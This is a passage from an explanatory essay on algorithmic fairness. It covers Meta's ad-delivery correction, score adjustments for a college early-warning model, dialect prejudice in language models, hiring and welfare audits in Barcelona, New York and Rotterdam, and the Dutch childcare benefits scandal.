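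With VRS on, an advertisement reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. Each pair used two separate audiences, so competing advertisers may explain some of the difference. But a landlord or employer with a fixed budget would probably reach fewer people of all kinds.

The hair-product advertisement, which went disproportionately to Black women without VRS, shows how this can happen. Under VRS, fewer Black users and fewer women saw it. In four of its six pairs, it reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it makes groups more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Six pairs of one advertisement are too few to show how often VRS does this to housing advertisements, but the settlement does not rule it out.

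The settlement also measures variance by the number of times an advertisement is shown rather than the number of people who see it. Suppose an advertisement is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each receive half of the showings, so the variance is zero if they also make up equal shares of the eligible audience.

Another gap is that Meta may choose which advertisements comply. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, 81 per cent must have a racial variance below 10 per cent. Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19 per cent of about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024 accounted for 79 per cent of all showings. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that it did so. But Meta proposes and pays the outside reviewer,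 with the Justice Department's consent, and the reviewer works from summary figures that Meta supplies and receives no information on costs.

The settlement does not cover job and credit advertisements, and the correction was much weaker for them. The hair-product advertisement's audience was about 43 to 44 per cent Black when the advertisement was declared as housing, but 55 to 60 per cent Black when it was declared as a job or credit advertisement, not far below the 60 to 65 per cent without VRS. This again rests on a single advertisement, but it is what one would expect if Meta corrected most where the law required it to.

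Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They split each $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons with VRS, this reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The method doesn't guarantee that ads are shown equally to each group, and many advertisers lack the data to use it themselves, though Meta could do it for them. Still, the result shows that the extra cost came from how Meta built its correction and wasn't necessary for greater equality.

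### Corrections without access to the model

Colleges use early-warning systems to predict which new students may not finish their courses, so that advisers can contact them. A college usually buys such a system from a vendor and can't retrain it or see how it works, but it can adjust the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether adjusting the scores is enough.

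Researchers used 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario, Canada. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a similar one and treated it as locked. The model predicted whether a student would complete the course in the permitted time. They tested six corrections from the research literature on 42,138 records that they had not used to train the model.

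- *GetFair* looks for a single threshold that balances accuracy and fairness for everyone.
- *Decoupled classifiers* readjust the scores separately for each group.
- *Reject option* changes uncertain predictions near the threshold, in favour of a group it treats as disadvantaged.
- *MBS*, short for modification with bias scores, reverses the predictions that seem most affected by group membership.
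- *Bias mitigation* uses a substitute model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and corrects some predictions accordingly.
- *GBCP*, or group-balanced conformal prediction, sets thresholds that flag about half of each group.

McConvey and colleagues call a prediction of success "positive", which reverses the usual meaning of a false positive, so the table uses other terms. A student is "missed" if the model predicted success but the student did not finish, and "wrongly flagged" if the model predicted failure but the student finished. Each cell gives the figure for domestic students first, then for international students.

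| Correction | Missed, among those who did not finish | Wrongly flagged, among those who finished | All students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 56% | 8% / 2% | 24% / 8% |
| GetFair | 50% / 56% | 5% / 2% | 21% / 8% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 44% / 56% | 8% / 2% | 24% / 8% |
| Reject option | 38% / 58% | 12% / 2% | 29% / 8% |
| MBS | 44% / 55% | 8% / 2% | 24% / 9% |
| Bias mitigation | 44% / 77% | 8% / 1% | 24% / 4% |
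| GBCP | 16% / 9% | 37% / 50% | 53% / 56% |

Several corrections hardly changed anything, but bias mitigation made many predictions worse. It changed 706 predictions from failure to success, all for international students. The published rates imply that about four in five of those students did not finish. Without the correction, an adviser might have contacted them.

Reject option and bias mitigation both depend on identifying the disadvantaged group, and these implementations treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of domestic students, so both corrections widened the gap they were supposed to close. The researchers repeated bias mitigation with 20 different random starting points and got the same result each time.

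They then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Reject option now narrowed the gap from about 16 percentage points to 8.6, but the share of domestic students it missed rose from 44 to 50 per cent. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because its adapted code could correct predictions only for a minority group.

McConvey and colleagues describe the two failures as favouring a group that was already advantaged. That is right if a prediction of success benefits a student, for example by sparing them the stigma of a warning. But if a flag brings useful help, international students were already worse off, because the uncorrected model failed to flag 56 per cent of those in difficulty. Moving more of them off the list was then a mistake, even if they were the disadvantaged group. The code was built on assumptions about which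 prediction was good for a student and which group needed help, and a group's size is not evidence for either.

The correction for gender illustrates "fairness theatre", the study's term for metrics that improve on a college's dashboard while students' burdens stay the same or get worse. Before correction, the model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the women who finished and 7 per cent of the men. MBS cut both figures below 1 per cent, nearly closing the gap, by predicting success for almost everyone. Among students who did not finish, the share it failed to flag rose from 56 to 84 per cent for women and from 41 to 73 per cent for men.

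GBCP, by contrast, missed few students in difficulty but flagged about half of the college's intake. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have around 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues consider that many flags useless for deciding whom to contact first. A college that offered something that took less work than a meeting, such as a message about tutoring, might accept so many unnecessary flags in order to miss fewer students.

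None of the methods reliably helped students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with people who had not answered. Without correction, the model wrongly flagged a third of the students in this group who finished. The test data included only 42 students from the group, and the published rates imply that 18 of them finished, so a third is six people. Those numbers are too small to measure a disparity precisely or for most of the methods to learn a separate correction.

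We cannot learn from this study how accurate the vendor's own model was, and another programmer might have written the two faulty corrections differently. The more general finding is that a college, working from the outside, could have noticed the widening gap by checking the results for each group, but could not have found out why the model expected international students to succeed or changed what it predicts.

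### Harms from language models

The health score and the early-warning system produce a ranking or a flag, so researchers can count who gets help. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also do harm through the text they generate about people, so the distinction between allocative and representational harm is especially important for them.

Allocative harms, such as a refused loan, usually involve a particular decision at a particular time, so they are relatively easy to measure. Representational harms, which lower a group's standing, are more diffuse. One form that Edenberg and Wood mention is choosing one group as the norm. A system that writes "athlete" for men and "female athlete" for women makes men the norm. One such phrase does little damage, but millions of them may influence how people see women's sport, and this effect would not be visible in any single decision.

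A stereotype may also influence who gets a job. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. They gave language models short social media texts in this dialect and in standard American English. One pair contrasted "they be feelin too real" with "they feel too real". The texts never mentioned the writer's race.

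For each text, the researchers asked a model to complete a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be". They then measured how likely the model was to choose words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". If x is the word, t the text and v(t) the question containing it, they compared the average of

P(x | v(t))

for texts in each dialect. Some of the texts were translations of one another with the same meaning, and others were unrelated posts. They called the method matched guise probing, after experiments in which people hear the same content in two accents and judge the speakers.

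In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked directly about African Americans, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. When they supplied text in African American English without mentioning race, the models described the speakers in words close to the stereotypes that white Americans had expressed in surveys in the 1930s. Other dialects and misspelled texts did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English cannot explain the result.

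Hofmann and colleagues also gave the models artificial tasks, in which the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The models then judged invented trials where, unlike in a real court, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They chose conviction 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. The tests show that dialect alone could change a model's decision, but not how large the effect would be if the model also had an applicant's qualifications or a full case file.

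The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to find out whether this training had reduced the prejudice. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developers train it to give answers that people prefer. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
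|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change was large, but the second could easily be due to chance. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human feedback. But larger models showed a similar pattern, with less prejudice than smaller ones when race was explicit and more when it was not. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had removed the kind of racism they knew to look for. Developers did not usually train models to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, or test whether they did.

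The most recent model in the study was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so these figures describe an earlier generation of models. To check a current model, an employer would need to vary the dialect of an application as well as the applicant's name. Developers can also try to correct a model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and answering. The same check would be useful there, because if developers found the relevant activations with questions that name racial groups, the correction might not change how the model responds to dialect.

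How researchers describe the problem partly determines what they look for. Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025), in *Moving beyond harm*, reviewed a random sample of 50 papers on discriminatory language technology, published in 2022 in the main archive for computational linguistics research. Most described the problem as "harm", and the usual explanation was that a system had become biased by learning from biased data. Nearly all dealt only with technical solutions. Only 22 tried to explain why the behaviour they studied was wrong, and only 25 cited any non-technical literature on the subject.

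That finding is unsurprising, since researchers who publish in a technical archive tend to propose technical solutions. The lack of explanation is more serious, because a team that hasn't decided why a stereotype is wrong has little basis for choosing which ones to test for. Schulz and colleagues would replace "harm" with "injustice" as the central term to draw attention to the social structures around a system. This wider view might have led more researchers to ask about dialect, which Americans have long used as a reason to refuse people jobs and housing. But Hofmann and colleagues still needed a statistical test to discover that the models did something similar.

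### Why the health correction did better

The researchers found out why the health score was unequal before anyone corrected it. They also had something better to predict, because the hospital's files recorded illness as well as cost. The Ontario college would have had neither advantage. Its model counts students who transfer to another institution, run out of money or fail their exams as the same kind of failure. A college that controlled the model might try to predict who would benefit from seeing an adviser, but one with access only to the scores can do little more than move students across a threshold.

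The less successful corrections improved the measure their designers had chosen but did little for, or worsened, something it left out. VRS equalised showings, but fewer people saw the advertisements. MBS equalised wrongful flags, but more students in difficulty went without help. Human feedback improved what models said when race was explicit. Even the 84 per cent improvement in the health score needs some caution, because the researchers measured it in chronic conditions and had included predicted health in the new target. Comparing the blood tests of patients with the same score would be a more independent check.

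A correction can be justified even if it moves a burden from one group to another. If a care-management programme has a fixed number of places, every Black patient whom the new score brings in takes a place from someone else. This is justified because the new patients are, on average, sicker. A correction is much harder to justify if it removes struggling students from an adviser's list, or makes a housing advertisement reach fewer people when a simpler method would have reached more.

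Smart Check's correction also looked successful on old records but behaved differently with new applicants, so a test in live use is better evidence than a test on stored data. Of the corrections discussed in this section, only Meta's was tested in live use, and Imana and colleagues could measure only who saw an advertisement, not whether VRS helped anyone find a home.

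## What a bias audit can find and what it misses

Imana and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta and counted whom they reached. Someone auditing a hiring tool or a welfare model also counts results, but usually from decisions that an institution has already made. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what to count and obtaining records that allow a sound comparison are harder.

### The procedure

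Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's hiring software treats women fairly. She has to choose which groups to compare, such as women and men, or women over 50 and men over 50, and which outcome to measure, such as a high score, an interview or a job. She also needs a reference population, the people whose chances she will compare. If she chooses the applicants, she will not notice that the company advertised the job only where men would see it. If she chooses everyone in the region who could do the job, she will notice the imbalance, but she can't tell from the numbers alone whether the advertising or people's own preferences caused it.

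She then works out what share of each group the software selected and compares the shares:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8, exactly the limit in the four-fifths rule. A gap can also arise by chance, so she tests it. A common test divides the difference between the two rates by the size of difference that chance would typically produce:

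z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the rate for both groups together. In the example, z is 0.10 / 0.07, or about 1.4. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, z would be 4.5, and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 100,000. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, so it is hard to interpret without the group sizes.

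The auditor can also compare error rates, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, but only if the records show which decisions were mistaken, and hiring records seldom do.

### Barcelona's job-matching service

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with vacancies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies, recorded between September 2017 and September 2022. The agency's process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer decides whom to hire.

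Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell found larger gaps when looking at shortlisting and separating the vacancies by pay and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
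| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Each of the three ratios below 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, including the one for the best-paid jobs, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 per cent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted, so a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted.

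Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of overall results would have reported the system as fair. An audit of hires would have done so, but an equally simple audit of shortlisting might not have. In 2017 the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points, and the overall rate was around 18 per cent. If the two groups were about the same size, the lower rate was roughly 0.7 times the higher one. By 2022 the gap had fallen to 1.3 points. The figure for hires is also less reliable, because the agency did not systematically record what happened after it sent out a shortlist.

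The records don't show why women did worse. They contain no qualifications or work experience, so the shortlisted men may have been better suited to some of the jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts, not candidates, did the matching. But the analysts might have considered the hours that candidates wanted.

For non-binary candidates, the ratio was 0.295. About ten of their 285 pairings led to a shortlist, compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.53, and the range would be wider if a few people accounted for many of the pairings. The agency also forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this is weaker evidence because it forwarded only about one in 200 of the pairings that involved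 Spanish candidates. At that rate, it would be expected to forward one or two of the 285, and there was nearly a one in four chance that it would forward none.

Nobody aged 55 or over appears at any stage, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. An impact ratio could not have revealed this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the candidates with official labour-force figures. The agency may have failed to reach older workers, analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age, so deliberate exclusion was possible. But candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. Prejudice against older workers would probably increase gradually with age, so their absence from 55 onwards looks more like missing data.

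TalentClue's vendor did not give the agency or the auditor its matching and ranking rules, or the results of any fairness tests. Nobody recorded which profiles a search left out, or why an analyst rejected someone. The audit therefore can't show whether a woman who missed a shortlist ranked low in TalentClue's results or whether an analyst saw her profile and passed over it.

Galdón-Clavell founded and runs Eticas, a firm that sells audits. An EU research project funded this one, but the paper recommends continuous monitoring, which would create more work for such firms. Its figures therefore need careful checking, and at least one pair is inconsistent. The paper counts 242 candidates from outside the EU and says the agency forwarded 0.077 per cent of them, but even one person out of 242 would be 0.4 per cent. The case for monitoring is still good, since someone who audited the agency only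 in 2022 would have seen little of the earlier gap between men and women.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

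The law sets no pass mark. If a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer can publish that result and keep using the tool, though doing so may break other discrimination laws. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. So one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

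For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as job seekers might. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices to candidates. The researchers call this "null compliance" because they could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but candidates who don't know about a tool have little reason to complain.

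The ratios that employers did publish were mostly high. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wright and colleagues' collection contained 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of them above 0.8. The other 4 per cent is about 15 ratios, enough for every report to contain one, so the figure does not show that 96 per cent of the audits passed, as Galdón-Clavell takes it to. Employers with poor results may also have kept them private. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

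By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 per cent of such companies use software to track applicants, although not all of that software falls under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The consultants Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found almost none. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

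### How an untested tool can pass

An employer can comply with the law even if nobody has tested the tool on that employer's applicants. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if the jobs are different. One that already uses the tool may rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributes its own records. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a small firm, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. At a larger firm, it selects 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women. The ratio for the pooled data is 0.93, and the small firm can publish that figure.

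If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data. The city requires an explanation of where the test data came from but sets no other standards for them. Results can also be misleading when candidates do not state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 200 candidates is unknown. If all of them were women and the tool selected 50, the true ratio would be 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold. That is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

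When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) criticises this metric for ignoring differences elsewhere in the distribution. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, women are one-ninth as likely as men to get an interview. The law also does not require anyone to check whether high scorers are better at the job, the omission Narayanan criticised.

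Some auditors want to do more than the law requires. Lam, Lange and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, think mathematics alone cannot capture the effects of bias (*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024). They also examine how a company governs its tool and assesses the risks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city leaves auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for Eticas, explain that it has criticised the law and also built software to help employers comply with it (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

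A more detailed standard might not solve the problem. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied five audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. The standard's writers wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use where tests had shown it failed. All five audits could count as compliant, but none set such limits, partly because the standard often told laboratories only to "address" or "consider" an issue.

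### Small groups, unseen outcomes and evasive owners

The City of New York illustrates its rules with an invented audit of 14 combinations of sex and race. Only one group, Native American or Alaska Native women, has a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, which gave them a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave this ratio out because the group makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still publish the group's selection rate. Leaving it out prevents a false alarm, but could also hide real discrimination against the same small groups year after year.

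Ferrara recommends calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size. In the city's example, the gap would have been significant under the test described above only if the tool had selected 4 or fewer of the 17 women, a ratio of 0.45 or less. An auditor could detect smaller gaps by combining several years of records, provided the tool had not changed.

Employers also do not know how the people they rejected would have performed. Suppose a company hires 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and 30 of the recruits in each group do well. The company can measure no difference between the groups. But if 6 of the rejected men and 18 of the rejected women would also have done well, the company turned away 17 per cent of the capable men and 38 per cent of the capable women. Access to the software would not reveal this, because the rejected candidates never did the job.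 To find out, the company would have to hire some low-scoring candidates at random, much as Amsterdam planned to inspect some welfare applications at random. In Barcelona, the agency did not systematically learn how even the shortlisted candidates fared, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare error rates at all.

A dishonest owner can also make a system behave better during an audit. An auditor who submits pairs of nearly identical résumés with different names may be easy to recognise, and the owner could give each pair equal scores. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider an owner who alters answers in response to the disparity the auditor has found so far. Their method can still estimate the disparity if the chance of a corrupted answer to any one comparison stays below a half, but it could fail if the owner corrupts answers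 more often.

Records of past decisions are harder to fake than answers to test questions, but in New York a vendor may collect the records and pass them to the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues also mention "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or models that give the most favourable results.

### What better access would settle

Many of the gaps in the Barcelona audit come from missing records or the vendor's secrecy. An agency could insist on better terms when it buys software, but some questions would remain even then.

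| Question about the Barcelona service | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did TalentClue rank women lower? | Its ranking rules, or permission to run test searches |
| Did analysts filter by age or sex? | A log of their filters and keywords |
| Who never appeared in the results? | A record of the profiles left out |
| Were shortlisted men better qualified? | Data on qualifications and experience |
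| Would rejected women have done the job well? | A trial that gives some of them the job at random |
| Should employers be able to choose staff by age? | A moral and legal argument |

People who challenge a system from outside usually have the least access. In a US discrimination case, for example, a claimant may have to show that a less discriminatory model would perform as well, but she rarely has the data or computing power to build one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that requires fewer resources. The claimant trains as few as seven small models that strike different balances between accuracy and equality, then uses a formula to predict the best balance a larger model could achieve. If the company's model falls well short of that, a fairer alternative probably exists. So far the researchers have tested the method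 only in small experiments on synthetic data, and the company would still have to provide a sample of its training data and an estimate of the model's size.

Even complete access would not settle whether an institution's purpose is legitimate, the question Narayanan raised about COMPAS. It also would not tell an auditor which categories to use. The Barcelona audit groups candidates by origin as Spanish, EU and non-EU, so it could not show whether the service treated Moroccans differently from Americans. New York's law requires comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age or disability, so an auditor who did only the minimum would not have noticed the missing older workers. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that prominent audits of language models concentrate on consequential decisions such as hiring and child protection, which leaves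 stereotyping in everyday uses less examined.

### Disparities that nobody had measured

Some researchers warn of "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a bad system look trustworthy. New York's law makes this easy, but it has also produced new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues have combined the published results in an open dataset, which other researchers can use to compare tools and auditors.

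The Barcelona audit is stronger evidence for the method. Barcelona Activa had no way of detecting the disparities in its own service. Interviews might have found women who felt overlooked by the agency, but each candidate knows only her own case. The interviews could not have shown that women and men had equal chances of being shortlisted for jobs paying under €15,000, but not for better-paid ones.

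The audit also avoided what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap by measuring the results of the whole process, including the analysts' decisions, although it could not separate the analysts' influence from TalentClue's. The agency now knows to investigate full-time and mid-salary vacancies first. It could record the keywords and filters that analysts use for these vacancies, have a second analyst review some of the rejected profiles, and then measure the shortlisting rates again.

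## What a structural inquiry can find and what it misses

The audit in Barcelona depended on five years of recorded decisions. A structural inquiry can start with an institution's forms, rules and contracts, before the institution has scored anyone. It can also include people who are missing from the records because they never managed to apply.

### The procedure

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the invented city suspects immigrants. She might start with the "origin" column in its files and look for the first form that included the question and the reason officials gave for asking it. Perhaps they wanted to know who needed an interpreter, and years later somebody passed the answers to the fraud team. She could then read the benefit rules, the inspectors' instructions and the contract with the software company to learn what a family loses over a small mistake, whether an inspector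 has to explain an accusation, and whether the company earns more when the city recovers more money.

Next she interviews applicants, inspectors and developers. She needs to include people whose investigations went smoothly, and native-born applicants as well as immigrants. If poor native-born families describe the same hostility, the office may distrust everyone who asks for money, and her explanation has to change.

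One reason to interview claimants is that other people misjudge their views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

### Rotterdam's welfare score

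Journalists tested a welfare model used in Rotterdam, and scholars later studied its categories, so the two methods can be compared on one system. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules and each year investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. During some home visits, investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

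For an investigation published in 2023, Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code from the city. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed them in the source code of a file of charts. The journalists compared how often different groups scored in the top tenth. They also made edited copies of the data, for example with everyone changed to a man or everyone changed to a woman, and ran these through the model.

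| Comparison | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| People with poor Dutch, compared with people with good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Women, compared with men | 1.25 |
| People with money problems, compared with people without | More than 2 |
| A struggling migrant mother, compared with a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics | More than 5 |

The figure for money problems compares people's actual records, while the figures for language and for the migrant mother come from edited copies. None of the figures is an error rate. The city withheld the results of its past investigations, so the journalists could not work out whether the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men.

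They did find serious faults in the training data. People under 27 made up about 7 per cent of the city's recipients, so a representative sample would have included about 880 of them, but the data contained 52. Yet age influenced the scores more than any other variable. The city evaluated the model and found it only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 per cent of cases. A 50 per cent improvement would raise that to about 32 per cent, so about two in three investigations would still find no breach.

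*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) approaches the same model through the history of Dutch welfare. Early welfare states favoured households with a male breadwinner and judged mothers by their morals. From the 1970s on, Dutch governments tied benefits more closely to finding work, and people who could not comply came under suspicion. The paper also draws on the historian Chelsea Schields, who studied publicly funded Dutch research from the 1970s that linked Surinamese and Antillean family life with single motherhood and reliance on welfare.

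With this history in mind, van Schie and colleagues selected 14 of the model's 315 indicators from a list that a Rotterdam alderman had made public in 2021. The 14 included a woman's age at the birth of her first child, the length of her current relationship, and the number of days since the city had required her to learn Dutch. Few of the 315 described anything a person had done, and the list lacked items as obvious as whether someone met the legal conditions for the benefit. They conclude that the model continued an old practice of policing mothers whom officials considered undeserving.

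### Could the city have known in advance?

Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have identified these biases before using the model by studying its categories and their history. Part of this claim is well supported. Officials could ask why a fraud model contains a person's sex, number of children and fluency in Dutch without knowing its error rates. Rotterdam's Court of Audit examined the variables and named fluency as a possible source of unwanted discrimination. In 2021 the city removed sex and several language variables, though it kept age, number of children and age at first birth.

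But van Schie and colleagues wrote after Lighthouse had published its results, so they already knew which group to look for. The list gives each indicator's importance, which normally measures how strongly it affects the scores, not whether it raises or lowers them. The list also gives a poor idea of how indicators work together. Lighthouse found parents over-represented among high scorers by a factor of 1.7, but when it made everyone in the data a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other things that parents tended to have in common. Turkish speakers were under-represented among the people the model flagged, which a reader who expected it to penalise every migrant group would not have predicted.

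So the city could have recognised the danger in advance, but it could not have learned the size or direction of the bias from the list alone. It could have learned more from a statistical test. Van Schie and colleagues say such tests are often difficult before a system is in use, but Rotterdam's code already included a script to check whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had never used the script. In a fairer trial of the historical method, researchers would receive another city's list of indicators and write down which groups they expect to score highly before anyone runs the model.

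### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Rotterdam's model affected who faced an investigation. In the childcare benefits scandal, much of the damage came from what officials did afterwards.

The Dutch government paid up to 96 per cent of a low-income family's childcare costs, paying in advance and settling the final amount later. From 2013 the tax authorities used a risk classification model to score each application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had raised them. Families' payments stopped as soon as the model selected them. The government was wrong to tell Amnesty International that considering citizenship in this way did not make nationality a risk factor, because the answer to the citizenship question changed the score.

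Officials also used nationality without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

The authorities could reclaim everything they had paid a family over a missing signature or a late payment of the family's own share of the costs. A family that received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of its share could owe the full €12,000. If parents whom officials had labelled fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them repay in instalments. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. Some parents lost their homes. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so they had little to base an appeal on.

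Nobody knows exactly how many families suffered, but by mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority documented how the tax administration had used nationality. That December a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet then admitted that people with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to be investigated. In December 2021 the Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of data on dual nationality.

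It is much harder to say how much of this the algorithm caused. In its full study, Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. In the accompanying press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), it attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of people to the system. The study's more cautious account has better support, because the government had begun its harsh approach in 2011, two years before the model, and officials also chose families by hand. Lighthouse Reports likewise considers the extent of the model's role unclear.

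An invented example can separate the effect of selection from the effect of the recovery rules. The authorities investigate 200 of 1,000 foreign families and 100 of 1,000 Dutch families. A quarter of the investigated families have failed to pay €300, and each of them must return €12,000.

| Policy | Foreign / Dutch families investigated | Total reclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 / 100 | €900,000 |
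| Equal selection, same recovery rule | 150 / 150 | €900,000 |
| Original selection, reclaim only the missing €300 | 200 / 100 | €22,500 |

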